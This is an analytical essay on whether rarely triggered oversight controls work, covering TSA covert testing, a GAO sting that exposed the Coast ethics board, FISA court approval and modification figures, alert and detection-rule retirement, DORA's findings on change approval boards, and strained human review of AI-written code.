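A covert test sends a person through the checkpoint with a physical object instead of using the artificial pictures. In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security got mock explosives or banned weapons past the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) in 67 of 70 attempts. Officials confirmed the figure to CNN, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *TSA screeners failed to detect banned explosives, weapons at multiple airports*. In one attempt, a metal detector sounded, but the officer who patted the tester down missed the fake bomb taped to his back.

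The pat-down failure would never show up in a threat image projection score, which covers only what a screener sees on the X-ray screen. *Frustrated Travelers* (Roth, 2016), a later account by the department's inspector general, John Roth, describes the 2015 work as a test of the TSA's automated target recognition software as well as its checkpoint screeners. Roth had told Congress in November 2015 that the aim was to test the checkpoint as a whole and not its separate parts (quoted in techyes, *TSA screening ineffective homeland security report 2015*, 2015). He blamed technology, procedures and human error, and said that "layers of security" were "simply missing". The 3 catches in 70 don't contradict the 88% at the European airport, because a screener can be good at spotting guns in suitcases while the checkpoint fails to find a bomb under a shirt.

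If the 70 attempts were independent, they would be consistent with a true catch rate of about 1% to 12%, but they may not have been independent. ABC News reported that the tests covered dozens of airports, while the Washington television station WJLA later put the number at eight. If testers used the same hiding place repeatedly, the later failures added little evidence. Real attackers may also know less about the system's weaknesses than testers who were trying to beat it, and would have more reason to look nervous, since testers know they will be released. The tests therefore established that the checkpoints had serious gaps, but not what share of real attackers would get through.

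The TSA's own catches are even less reliable evidence of how well screening works. WJLA notes that the agency often posts photographs of items its officers confiscate, including, in one batch, batarangs, the throwing blades used by Batman. The photographs show that the checkpoint catches some prohibited items, but not how well it would work against someone who had planned to get past it.

Roth counts eight covert audits of passenger and baggage screening since 2004, and one published in 2011 had found significant vulnerabilities four years before the 2015 result. In a November 2017 headline, cited in *Using Risk-Based Security to Quantify the Number of Firearms Missed*, Forbes reported that screening missed 70% of fake weapons and called this an improvement. Without the details of both sets of tests, outsiders can't tell whether the checkpoints got better or the tests got easier.

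Those details are mostly secret. The DHS inspector general's office (DHS OIG) says its covert-test results contain classified or otherwise restricted information, so it discusses them publicly only in general terms. It issued the report on its most recent known audit on November 1, 2025, without a public miss rate. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, DHS had classified a key finding as Top Secret and limited access to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership.

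Federal rules gave the TSA 90 days to state whether it accepted the findings and what it would do about them. By late March 2026, nearly five months after the report, it had not replied. Kristi Noem, by then the former homeland security secretary, had told lawmakers that all the recommendations were already in place, but the inspector general wrote that he had received no evidence of this. The auditors had also questioned a 2025 decision to let passengers keep their shoes on, because scanners might not detect a threat hidden in footwear. The government had retired this screening step, and the people running the checkpoints could not read what the testers had found about it.

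The problem predates the latest audit, since the congressional audit office, GAO, recommended in 2016 that the TSA track whether anyone carried out the recommendations from covert tests. According to a commentary published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a test whose results are ignored can be far worse than no test. That seems right if officials cite the testing as proof of safety, because the tests then create confidence without leading to any repairs. A kill condition for a checkpoint should therefore name who receives the test results and the date by which that person must act.

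### Why the checkpoints stayed open

A 96% miss rate would meet almost any kill condition based only on sensitivity. The US government instead set out to retrain its screeners and improve their equipment. According to Roth (2015), Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson summoned the TSA's leaders within 24 hours of seeing the preliminary results and ordered a plan of action. Johnson reassigned the agency's acting head once the results became public.

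The usual reason for keeping a checkpoint that misses weapons is deterrence. Schneier (2015), in *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints*, calls the result bad, but he has long argued that screening only needs to be good enough that a sensible plotter won't rely on getting through. A plotter who is caught may go to prison and expose the rest of the plot, so even a moderate risk can deter him.

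By that standard, improving a weak checkpoint can help a great deal. Suppose a plot needs five people to carry weapons through separately, and the checkpoint has the same independent chance of catching each. At the 2015 catch rate of about 4%, all five would get through about 80% of the time. At a catch rate of 20%, they would all get through 33% of the time, even though the checkpoint would still miss four weapons in five. A weak checkpoint gives much less protection against a lone attacker, because only one person has to get through.

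As in the inspection game, deterrence depends on the risk that attackers believe they face. Officials therefore have a legitimate reason to keep miss rates secret, since attackers could use them to estimate their chances. Secrecy is also convenient for officials, because nobody outside can then hold them to a pass mark.

The absence of successful attacks doesn't prove that screening deters them, since few people may want to attack aircraft anyway. Houston learned what its red-light cameras did by switching them off, but no government is likely to stop screening passengers as an experiment. Deterrence is also a reason to have some credible check, but not to keep every current step. The TSA can replace a scanner that repeatedly misses planted bombs, or drop a search that adds nothing to the others, and still screen every passenger.

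## An ethics board and a surveillance court that approved almost everything

In the United States, a research ethics board must approve a trial of an experimental drug or medical device before it begins, and a secret court rules on government applications to wiretap people for foreign intelligence. Critics have accused both of rubber-stamping. When GAO covertly tested one commercial ethics board, Coast IRB, by submitting a study that no careful board should have approved, Coast approved it unanimously.

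Government lawyers can't lie to a federal judge, so the surveillance court can't be tested with a deliberately false application. The evidence about the court comes from counts of how often it changes applications before approving them, and from audits of the facts in the applications. The court changes a large share of what the government proposes, but auditors found more than 400 errors and gaps in the evidence behind 29 applications.

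### The surgical gel

Americans call a research ethics board an institutional review board, or IRB. Most used to be part of universities and hospitals, but by the 2000s independent companies were doing a growing share of the work and charging the firms whose studies they reviewed. A House subcommittee asked GAO to check whether these companies reviewed studies properly. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes the test that Kutz's investigators at GAO ran in 2008.

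The investigators invented a company, a gel to help women heal after surgery, and a researcher, for whom they forged a CV and a medical licence. They wrote the study plan (the *protocol*) from material on the internet, kept parts of it vague and mentioned animal tests that never took place. The gel matched several examples of "significant risk" devices in guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices. The investigators sent everything to three independent boards, which they picked because the initial paperwork looked light.

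*Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012), the transcript of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's hearing on the results, describes the protocol in more detail. The protocol called for pouring a litre of the gel into a woman's abdomen after an operation, while the surgeon was out of the room. It named an ingredient that made up 2.5% of the gel but did not identify the rest. The subcommittee's chairman, Bart Stupak, said GAO had based the protocol on a real study of a product that the FDA withdrew after deaths and infections.

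Coast mainly asked for a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could understand. The investigators rewrote the form, and the board approved the study by seven votes to none. In its minutes, the board described the gel as "probably very safe". Coast never asked for the animal results. The board's chair told congressional staff that she had relied on a colleague's recommendation and had not read the full protocol.

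### Why the two refusals matter

The other two boards wanted far more information than the investigators could make up. One asked for the animal results and found no evidence of quality control for sterility. Its manager, who feared the gel could cause infection or sepsis, called the protocol a "piece of junk" and did not pass it to her board. The other board asked who made the gel, where the surgery would take place and who would take the tissue samples. A member with 15 years' experience there called the protocol the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" and said the board had voted unanimously to reject it.

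These refusals show that a board could pass the test. If all three boards had approved the study, Coast could have argued that no reviewer would have spotted the problem from the documents alone. The airport results are harder to interpret because the published total does not show whether any checkpoint did well.

The comparison was not perfectly even, because the investigators told only Coast that the FDA had already cleared the gel for sale. Coast's board accepted this claim as a reason not to assess the risk any further. One of its doctors questioned the claim, but nobody checked it in the FDA's public database. He also wrote to his colleagues that a lack of FDA approval "won't affect my recommendation", so the false clearance probably does not explain the whole difference.

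GAO also did not establish that the gel would have hurt anyone, and Kutz noted in his testimony that his team did not verify the refusing boards' medical concerns. The case against approval rests instead on the protocol, which contained no evidence that the gel was safe, even though a board is supposed to judge whether the risks are reasonable before anyone takes them. At the hearing, Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, produced an expert's report, written the day before, which found no sound scientific basis for calling the ingredients unsafe. That reverses the burden of proof, and the expert could not have known what most of the gel was made of.

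One missed seed is limited evidence against a board, since even a good board will miss some bad studies. How Coast reached its decision is more damaging. The chair voted without reading the full protocol, nobody looked up the clearance, and the minutes covered the whole discussion in about a paragraph. These are faults in the board's process, so they would have affected other studies too.

The two stricter boards showed that they could recognise a dangerous plan, but none of the three boards in the test questioned the fake doctor's forged CV or licence. The licence sent to Coast was dated 1990, although the state requires doctors to renew every two years.

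Dueber complained that GAO had tested only three boards and asked why it had not chosen 40 or 50. The objection is fair if the test is used to draw conclusions about the whole industry. One approval in three attempts is consistent with a true approval rate from about 1% to 91%, and GAO had deliberately looked for boards with light paperwork. But the small sample does not excuse Coast, which approved the same protocol that the other two boards refused.

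### What Coast's earlier record could have shown

Coast's overall approval rate remained unclear at the hearing. Representative Diana DeGette suggested to Dueber that Coast had reviewed 352 protocols since 2002. He said he didn't know the exact number, and that he understood Coast had declined some protocols but didn't know how many. The committee asked him to supply the figures.

If Coast had approved all 352, the rule of three would put its true rejection rate below about 0.9%. A rate that low would look suspicious, but it could also reflect competent applicants. The committee learned more from the fictitious gel than it would have from that whole record, because the investigators knew the right answer.

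The government has only one surveillance court, so its lawyers have good reason to drop applications that the court would refuse. But a company with a weak study can look for an easier board. Coast advertised its speed and sent out a coupon for a free review, worth $1,300, with the slogan "Coast through your next study". If weak studies tend to go to lenient boards, a high approval rate is more worrying at a commercial board than at a court.

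Coast argued that it had followed the rules and was the victim of a crime. In a press release carried in Applied Clinical Trials' *Coast IRB Tells Congressional Committee Sting Operation Was Illegal and Harmful* (2009), it said that no client had ever defrauded it before. But Dueber told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that Coast had not checked doctors' credentials or FDA clearances in its other studies either, so it couldn't know whether earlier clients had defrauded it. Coast investigated the fake company only after receiving a letter from the committee, and a small team then found in three or four hours that the company didn't exist.

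Several ordinary FDA inspections of Coast had found minor violations but had not exposed the problem. An inspector typically spends a few days at a board and follows two or three studies through its files. This is a reasonable way to check procedures, but it is less likely to show how the board would handle a dangerous study. After a complaint in 2007, the agency looked into Coast's use of expedited review, which lets one experienced member approve minimal-risk research or minor changes. The FDA (2008) sent Coast a warning letter for misusing expedited review and barred it from using the process. The ban didn't affect the gel study, which went to the full board.

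The undercover test led Coast to close. On April 14, 2009, less than three weeks after the hearing, the FDA announced that Coast had agreed to stop reviewing new studies under FDA regulation. Pharmaceutical Processing World's *FDA Imposes Restrictions on Coast IRB due to Violations* (2009) reports that the restrictions could affect about 300 active studies and 3,000 investigators. Coast first promised a plan to correct its faults but soon decided to close, according to CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation*. Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* adds that Coast would close once other boards had taken over its studies. People were already taking part in those studies and needed a board to oversee them.

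### A government check that could not fail anyone

GAO also set up a fake ethics board, with a three-legged dog named Trooper as its president, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) registered it. The fake device company named this board as its overseer and gave a mailbox as its address. HHS then approved the company's "assurance", a document that researchers need before they can apply for federal research money.

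HHS received about 300 registrations and 300 assurance applications a month, and three employees handled them all. They checked that the forms were complete but didn't verify the information in them. Federal rules required the department to consider whether each board was adequate. Jerry Menikoff, who ran the responsible office, told the committee that this rule dated from 1974. In practice, staff had spent their time confirming that boards reviewing medical studies included a doctor or two. An inspector general's report in 1998 concluded that these checks did little to protect anyone, so the department simplified the process.

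Dropping a check that achieved little may well have been sensible, but it was a mistake to leave the impression that the check still existed. GAO put the assurance number on the fake company's website, and representatives of one of the boards that refused the gel said the number had made the company more credible. HHS officials told GAO that the process offered no meaningful protection against manipulation. An organisation that retires a check should tell the people who rely on it and stop issuing the certificate.

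### Two approval rates for one court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, set up under a 1978 law, usually hears only the government's side. Wakeman (2013), in *More FISC Details*, notes that the court approved over 99% of applications each year. The charge that the court is a rubber stamp is based on this figure.

Reggie Walton, then the presiding judge, answered the charge in letters to senators. His *July 29, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* (Walton, 2013) explained that the annual statistics covered only final applications. The government changed many applications before final submission and withheld others, often after hearing that a judge would not approve them. This is the selection effect described earlier, except that here the reviewer tells the applicant what would fail.

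The court then began counting how often its review changed a matter. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* (2013) reports that 24.4% of matters submitted from July to September 2013 changed substantively because of the court's questions or actions. Some changes were to the information the government provided, and others to the powers the court granted.

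Since 2015, Congress has required the courts' administrative office to publish how many applications the court grants, modifies and denies. The Department of Justice (2026) gives its own count of final applications for 2025 and the courts' count of proposed ones. The government must normally submit a proposed application at least seven days before the final one. The Justice Department's column below covers the 250 final applications that sought electronic surveillance. The courts' column also includes a few applications for physical searches only.

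| Outcome in 2025 | Final applications | Proposed applications |
|---|---|---|
| Granted without changes | 242 (97%) | 157 (61%) |
| Modified | 8 (3%) | 82 (32%) |
| Denied in part | none reported | 15 (6%) |
| Denied in full | 0 | 3 (1%) |
| Total | 250 | 257 |

The court approved every final application for electronic surveillance, but it granted only 61% of proposed applications as the government first wrote them. The courts' count treats an application as denied if the government withdrew it after learning that the court would not grant it, and such applications never appear among the final ones.

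The number of applications counted as modified depends heavily on the starting point. There were only three applications for business records in 2025. The Justice Department counted none of them as modified, while the courts counted all three.

The court modified or denied 39% of proposed applications in 2025. That is not evidence that it has become stricter since 2013, because the earlier figure of 24.4% was counted differently and covered only one quarter. The mix of applications may also have changed.

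### What a change to an application proves

The court's modification rate is a better guide to its activity than its final approval rate, because the court exerts its influence while applications can still be changed. If the judges approved every application as written, the government would have no reason to revise or withdraw any of them. The 2025 figures strongly suggest that the court reads its applications.

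But it is still a kind of firing rate, so it does not show whether the judges changed the right things. In the published totals, shortening an order by a week counts the same as protecting someone from surveillance. The law professor Stephen Vladeck told CIO, a technology magazine, that the 24.4% figure was "practically useless" without a better idea of what the court had changed.

Coast's review of the gel study supports his point. The board asked for a simpler consent form before it approved the study, so a similar count of changes would probably have included the study as modified. The change was worthwhile, since patients should understand what they are agreeing to, but it left a litre of an unidentified substance in the protocol. If Coast had asked every applicant for a simpler form, its modification rate would have been 100%, and it could still have approved every dangerous study.

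The courts' office could make the figure more useful by sorting the changes by what they did, such as removing a target, narrowing what the government may collect, shortening an order or only adding an explanation. This would show how often the court had limited the government's powers, without naming anyone under surveillance. A low number would still be ambiguous. Government lawyers learn what judges object to and write their next applications accordingly, so an effective court's modification rate may fall over time.

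### Checking the facts behind the applications

Neither approvals nor modifications show whether the facts in an application are true. The FBI introduced the "Woods Procedures" to check those facts in 2001, after finding problems in its applications, according to CBS News. Agents must keep a file of evidence that supports every factual statement in an application. The file stays with the FBI when the application goes to the judge.

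In December 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, published a review of four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The court had approved all four, a first application and three renewals. The review identified 17 significant errors or omissions, according to the radio station WRVO.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General then looked for similar problems in other cases. In March 2020, it reported its first results from a sample of 29 applications from October 2014 to September 2019 concerning Americans and other "US persons". Its final report, *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021), followed in September 2021. Klehm and Kurup (2021) reported in *Justice Department IG Releases Audit of FISA Procedures* that the 29 applications had failed to comply with the procedures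 in a total of more than 400 instances.

That total combines two kinds of failure. There were 209 errors, an average of about seven per application, and the Justice Department considered four of them material, meaning important enough to matter to the case. The Washington Examiner's *DOJ watchdog finds 'significant lapse' in how FBI follows important FISA evidence* reports more than 200 further instances in which the file did not adequately support a statement but officials later found support for it elsewhere. These were record-keeping failures and do not mean that the FBI told the court anything false.

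A wider check of more than 7,000 applications found at least 183, or up to 2.6%, with missing or deficient files. Such a check can find missing files, but verifying the facts in an application requires comparing it with its file. The office judged that non-compliance with the procedures was widespread.

FBI and Justice Department officials told the court that many of the errors were typos or similarly small mistakes, according to press reports collected by the Department of Justice. This is plausible, and if most of the 400 failures are misspelled names or wrong dates, the count exaggerates the danger. But the department that submits the applications also decided which of its errors were material. Even if only four errors were material, they could have affected up to four of the 29 applications, or 14%. The sample is small, so the true share could be considerably higher or lower.

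The audit could also have missed the kind of omission that made the Page applications so misleading. A file that supports every statement in an application can be complete even if the agent left out a fact that pointed the other way. Horowitz had criticised the FBI for not giving the court potentially exculpatory information from its sources. To find an omission, an auditor must search the wider investigation for evidence that should have been in the application.

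### How an active court misses false facts

A judge can see when an application is too broad, poorly reasoned or missing an important detail, and she can demand an explanation or refuse the order. But if an agent confidently misstates what an informant said, the application may look sound, and there is usually no opposing lawyer to challenge it.

Suppose the court receives 250 applications in a year (these numbers are invented). In 50 of them, the government asks for more power than its stated facts justify. Another 10 depend on a false statement, and the court would refuse them without it. If careful judges correct 45 of the first group and none of the second, the modification rate is 18%. Reading even more carefully, they might correct all 50 and raise the rate to 20%, but all 10 false applications would still get through. The rate could even fall if agents made more false statements, because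 weak applications would then look strong.

The Page case also shows why repeated approval of the same claims adds little assurance. Horowitz's office found that the FBI had not followed its policies for re-verifying facts carried over into the three renewal applications. The court therefore reviewed many of the same claims four times without an independent check of whether they were true. The Justice Department later concluded that at least some of the Page orders were invalid.

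The better ethics boards also accepted a forged licence because it looked real. They noticed the missing safety data because a competent reader could see that it was missing. More careful reading would probably not have exposed the forgery, but a call to the state medical authority would have. After the test, Coast added checks of licences, companies and FDA clearances to its procedures.

Horowitz's office recommended in 2020 that the FBI make a full inventory of its files. The FBI accepted the findings and pointed to reforms its director had already ordered. The audited applications date from 2014 to 2019, so they don't establish how accurate the FBI's applications are today. The modification figures for 2025 don't establish this either, because they come from the court's reading of the applications and not from a comparison with the evidence.

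A reform in 2024 addressed false statements only indirectly. Under the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, the surveillance courts must report each time they use their contempt powers, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. Punishing an agent who deceived a judge could deter others. But as with any check that never fires, a year without contempt findings could mean either that agents were truthful or that their false statements went unpunished.

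Regular audits of the underlying evidence would be more informative, and they are now practical because there are few enough applications. In 2025 the government filed 254 final applications for surveillance and searches. If independent auditors checked all of them and found no material error, the underlying error rate would be below about 1.2% by the rule of three, or three applications a year. With only the Woods files, the auditors could confirm what the FBI had written but not discover what it had left out, so they would also need access to the wider investigation.

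## Alerts and change approvals in software operations

Few organisations say how rarely a control must be triggered before they will consider removing it, but Google does for the alerts that tell its engineers when an online service is failing. *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of its book on site reliability engineering (SRE, the work of keeping services running), advises that alerting configuration that is "rarely exercised" should be "up for removal", along with the collection of data behind it. Its example of "rarely" is less than once a quarter, for some SRE teams. "Up for removal" leaves the decision to the team, so an alert that falls below this threshold is not removed automatically.

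### Which alerts the quarterly rule suits

Google's main reason for retiring alerts is that they add complexity. Somebody has to maintain the thresholds, code and dashboards that come with every alert, and a monitoring system can become so complicated that it is fragile and hard to change.

The chapter also argues that a page (an urgent message to the engineer on duty) interrupts someone's work or sleep, and that engineers who get too many pages start to skim or ignore them. The team that ran Bigtable, Google's internal database, once had so many alerts that it often missed the problems that affected users. It turned off its email alerts and temporarily loosened its performance target while it fixed the underlying faults. This is an argument against noisy alerts, but an alert that hasn't fired all quarter has interrupted nobody, so only the complexity argument supports removing it.

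Google can remove quiet alerts fairly safely because its engineers prefer to page on symptoms rather than causes. If a database refuses connections, users see error pages, and an alert on the error rate will fire whatever the cause. A team that removed a quiet alert on database connections will still learn of the failure, though it may take longer to find the cause. Google also tells engineers to ask whether a new alert detects an "otherwise undetected" condition, which is similar to the count Meiklejohn kept for his coding gate.

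The quarterly rule works badly for an alert that is the only warning of a rare fault users can't see. Suppose a company's backups fail once every two years on average. A perfect alert will be silent in 88% of quarters, and without it the company may discover the failure only when it needs the backup. The team could make a backup fail on purpose every quarter to exercise the alert and check that it works. Google's *Practical Alerting from Time-Series Data* opens with a traditional SRE blessing, "May the queries flow, and the pager stay silent," which suggests that Google's engineers don't treat silence in itself as a bad sign.

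### Security rules that almost never fire

Google's chapter leaves out the analysis of security breaches, where the quarterly rule would do much more damage. A security operations centre is a team that watches computer networks for intrusions. Its software compares network traffic with thousands of detection rules, each describing a trace that a particular kind of attack leaves.

*Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues, 2025) analysed 390 days of records from a commercial centre, covering two of its largest customers. The centre used about 290,000 rules and treated about 9,000 of them as background information only. Of the remaining 281,000, only 791 (about 0.3%) fired. A team that applied Google's threshold would have considered nearly all of these rules for removal.

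The centre reported 42 incidents in that time. For 10 of them, the only rules that fired were ones nobody had updated for more than two years. This is direct evidence against retiring rules by age, but weaker evidence against retiring rules for not firing, because an old rule may fire often.

One old rule had also been quiet, creating almost no work for the analysts. It was last updated in 2014 to detect Zeus, malware that generates long lists of web domains and tries them until one connects it to its operator. Most of the domains don't exist, so an infected computer produces a burst of failed lookups, which the rule detects. During the study, the rule helped to detect a different infection that used the same method. A team that had retired the rule because Zeus was out of date could have missed that infection.

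Removing the silent rules would not have saved the analysts' attention. The two customers' networks produced about 30 million alerts, and most of the unnecessary work came from a small fraction of the rules, which need repair. For example, one rule fired whenever somebody tried to open the administrator page of ColdFusion, a web program, and most of its false alarms came from systems that didn't run ColdFusion. Teuwen and colleagues suggest that it should fire only if the response indicates that the server granted access.

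Many of the silent rules may have had little relevant traffic to inspect. Over 70% of the rules inspect web traffic, but at the larger customer the sensors mainly monitored important servers, and over 90% of the traffic they picked up was domain lookups. Teuwen and colleagues therefore do not conclude that rules that inspect traffic content are ineffective.

The centre believed, from its dealings with customers, that it had missed no incidents within its scope. This is weak evidence that the rules caught everything, because an intrusion that both the centre and the customer missed would not appear in either one's records.

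### How to test a silent rule

A detection rule can be silent because no attack came, because the data it needs never arrives, or because somebody wrote it incorrectly. *APTInvestBench* (2026), a benchmark for investigating intrusions with incomplete records, lists documented ways that data goes missing. Sensors may cover only part of a network, some logs expire sooner than others, some systems record only a sample of traffic, and attackers delete logs to hide their activity. Its source for log deletion is an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners about the hacking group Volt Typhoon.

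The rule itself can also be faulty in several ways. *Sigma-Hunter* (2026) notes that a rule with valid syntax can still read the wrong log or use an invalid field. Converting a rule for another monitoring platform can change what it matches, according to *ARuleCon* (2026). Teams also add exceptions to stop false alarms, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that these accumulate and persist in rule collections. An exception that is too broad could hide a real attack.

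A team can separate these explanations with three checks:

1. Confirm that the data arrives. The team counts recent records from each source the rule reads, compares the count with the number of machines that should be reporting, and makes sure that the fields the rule uses aren't empty.
2. Replay a known event. The team runs the rule on a recording of a real attack, which should trigger it, and on ordinary traffic, which should not.
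3. Run a harmless simulation. Somebody on the live network leaves the same trace as an attack without doing any damage. For the Zeus rule, this could mean looking up a batch of nonexistent domains with the right structure. The team then checks whether an alert reaches an analyst.

| Result | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Few or no records arrive | The sensor or data feed is broken, or never covered those machines | Repair the feed, then search any surviving logs for attacks during the gap |
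| Records arrive, but the rule misses the replayed attack | The rule is wrong | Rewrite it and replay the attack |
| The rule catches the replay, but the simulation produces no alert | Live data differs from the recording, an exception hides it, or the alert goes astray | Trace the simulated event until it disappears |
| Both tests produce an alert | The rule works, and there may have been no such attack | Keep it while the threat could still affect the network |

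A replay can't expose a broken data feed, because the team supplies the data itself. A simulation tests the whole path from sensor to analyst, but usually with only one version of the attack. Hospitals need live tests for the same reason, since a change to a drug's code can stop a warning from firing even if nobody has changed the warning's logic.

The result of testing a rule also depends on which recordings are used. For *How It's Made*, Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi (2026) ran workshops in which 60 participants, mostly students, wrote rules for four attack scenarios. Participants could test a rule as often as they liked against a few visible recordings. The researchers then ran it against hidden recordings, which contained newer traffic or rarer systems. Participants had trouble writing rules that also worked on the hidden recordings.

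One scenario involved phpinfo, a page that can reveal a web server's configuration to an attacker. A weak rule matches "/phpinfo." in the requested address, so it would miss the same page under another name. A better rule matches the page's title in the server's reply. Both rules could pass a replay of the original incident, so a team should also replay a variant that the rule's author has never seen.

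Nobody can simulate an attack for each of 281,000 rules. It makes sense to start with one simulation per data feed, since a broken feed disables every rule that depends on it, and then test the rules for the most serious threats. A random sample can cover the rest. If 300 randomly chosen rules all pass, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% on the share of broken rules, which could still mean about 2,800 rules.

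The team can retire a rule if the software it protects is gone for good, or if another tested rule covers the same attacks. That a rule never fires is not enough reason to retire it, because a working rule requires no work from the analysts until it fires.

### DORA's case against change approval boards

Many companies require a *change advisory board*, made up of people outside the team that wrote a software change, to approve the change before its release. DORA, a research group now part of Google Cloud, recommends moving away from this kind of approval.

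DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) draws on a survey of almost 1,000 people. DORA recruited them through email lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on. They answered questions about how their organisation worked and about four outcomes: how often it released software, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly it recovered from failures, and what share of its changes caused a problem that needed fixing. DORA used these outcomes to sort respondents into four performance levels, with 12% in the lowest.

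DORA found that respondents whose organisations required an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group. It found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower failure rate. Its data supported the hypothesis that extra approvals slow delivery, which leads teams to release larger batches of changes less often, and more of those releases fail. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top-performing group, so a company might benefit just by explaining its existing process better.

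The report says earlier research found that heavyweight approval was "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which would mean that approval boards were associated with fewer failures. This is probably a slip, because the next paragraph says that finding no such benefit is consistent with earlier research.

DORA proposes replacing the change approval board's case-by-case approval with review by a colleague on the same team. This still satisfies the common regulatory requirement that nobody approves their own change. Automated tests and monitoring catch many bad changes early, and fixed limits can block others, such as a change that would raise computing costs too far. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* also recommends that teams flag high-risk changes for extra scrutiny. The board would still help coordinate teams, improve the process and decide business questions, such as whether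 an earlier release is worth the risk.

### How far the survey supports removing a board

The survey collected data at one point in time, so it can't show whether the boards came before the poor performance. According to DORA's own guidance, organisations often respond to unstable software by adding approvals. As an invented example, suppose ten companies where 30% of changes fail each create a board that cuts the rate to 25%, while ten others stay at 10% without one. In a survey, the companies with boards would then have two and a half times the failure rate of those without, even though every board had reduced failures.

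Company size could also explain part of the correlation. DORA found that organisations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse, and it suspects the causes are heavy approval processes and software whose parts depend closely on one another. If large companies tend to have both, removing the board would still leave them with interdependent software.

The finding on failure rates is weaker than it sounds because DORA reports them in six broad bands. The lowest band runs from 0% to 15%, so a board could cut a company's failure rate from 14% to 7% without changing its band. Respondents were also estimating their own organisation's results, and many probably knew which practices DORA favours. Even the 2.6 figure is consistent with some boards doing little harm. Only 12% of all respondents were in the lowest-performing group, so most of those whose organisations had boards must have been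 above it.

Other evidence points in the same direction but is not conclusive. *The New Change Management*, by an analyst at the research firm Forrester, reports that sending every change to a board did not correlate with better availability or failure rates. Effective change management in general did correlate strongly with better availability, which is a reason to be selective about what goes to the board rather than to drop all control. IT Revolution's *DevOps and CAB* (2023) summarises a talk about the restaurant chain Wendy's, which identified its board as the main constraint on releases and streamlined approval with Google Cloud's help. The participants say this made releases faster and better, but this is their own account of one company.

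A company can get better evidence about its own board by recording every change the board stops or alters, and checking whether a colleague or an automated test had already found the problem. It could also let randomly chosen teams release low-risk changes without the board, and compare their failures with those of the other teams. The survey is enough to justify running that experiment, especially where a board reviews every change regardless of risk, but not abolishing a board that has a record of catching serious problems.

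### Code review when AI writes the code

DORA's alternative relies on colleagues reading each other's changes, and AI tools have greatly increased the number of changes to read. Developers usually submit a change as a *pull request*, which a colleague reviews before anyone adds it to the shared code. The colleague reviews a finished piece of work, unlike a user who is prompted to approve an agent's individual commands.

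He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests merged per engineer, and the company reached it ten months later. By then, the total number of pull requests was 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. Review changed as follows:

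| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. If the shares and the total volume are measured from the same starting period, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

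The doubling in silent approvals per reviewer is a warning sign, because each reviewer had more to read and the number of commented reviews did not rise with it. Some of these approvals may have followed a careful review, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong may write nothing. About half of all pull requests already got only silent approval before the surge.

The available outcome measures did not get worse. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Much of the lost human review may have caught little that tests and automated review would miss, or the harm may take longer to appear. These measures also miss many defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain, as He and colleagues warn. Somebody has to notice a fault before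 reversing the change that caused it, and that may happen less often when fewer people read the code.

The company had already let part of its human review lapse and has no direct measure of what that review used to catch. He and his colleagues advise companies to set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, and to decide in advance which changes can skip human review.

Reviewers elsewhere also report falling behind. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Among those who could compare their work with how it was before AI-assisted coding, 56% said that keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. Forty-seven percent said that their reviews now more often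 fell short of the thoroughness they wanted, and 19% said that this happened less often. One interviewee said that "lots of people just rubber stamp" pull requests.

Only 9% of the people invited responded, and overloaded reviewers may have been keener than others to answer, or too busy to do so. The comparisons also depend on respondents' memories. But they agree with the records from the other company, which have neither weakness.

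The developers did see some benefits. In the survey, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards larger questions, such as a change's design and purpose, and 78% of those asked about AI review tools said the tools had improved the quality of their reviews. Yet people who used AI for review found it slightly harder to keep up than those who did not. Newman and colleagues suggest that heavy workloads lead people to adopt the tools. DORA's finding about boards has the same problem of cause and effect. The correlation doesn't show that AI review makes the workload worse, but it doesn't support the hope that the tools solve the problem by themselves either.

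*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites earlier figures from Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring developers' work. In its 2025 data on more than 10,000 developers, teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests, while review time rose by 91%. These figures add little to the two studies, because Faros AI has a commercial interest in the subject and teams that adopt AI heavily may differ in other ways.

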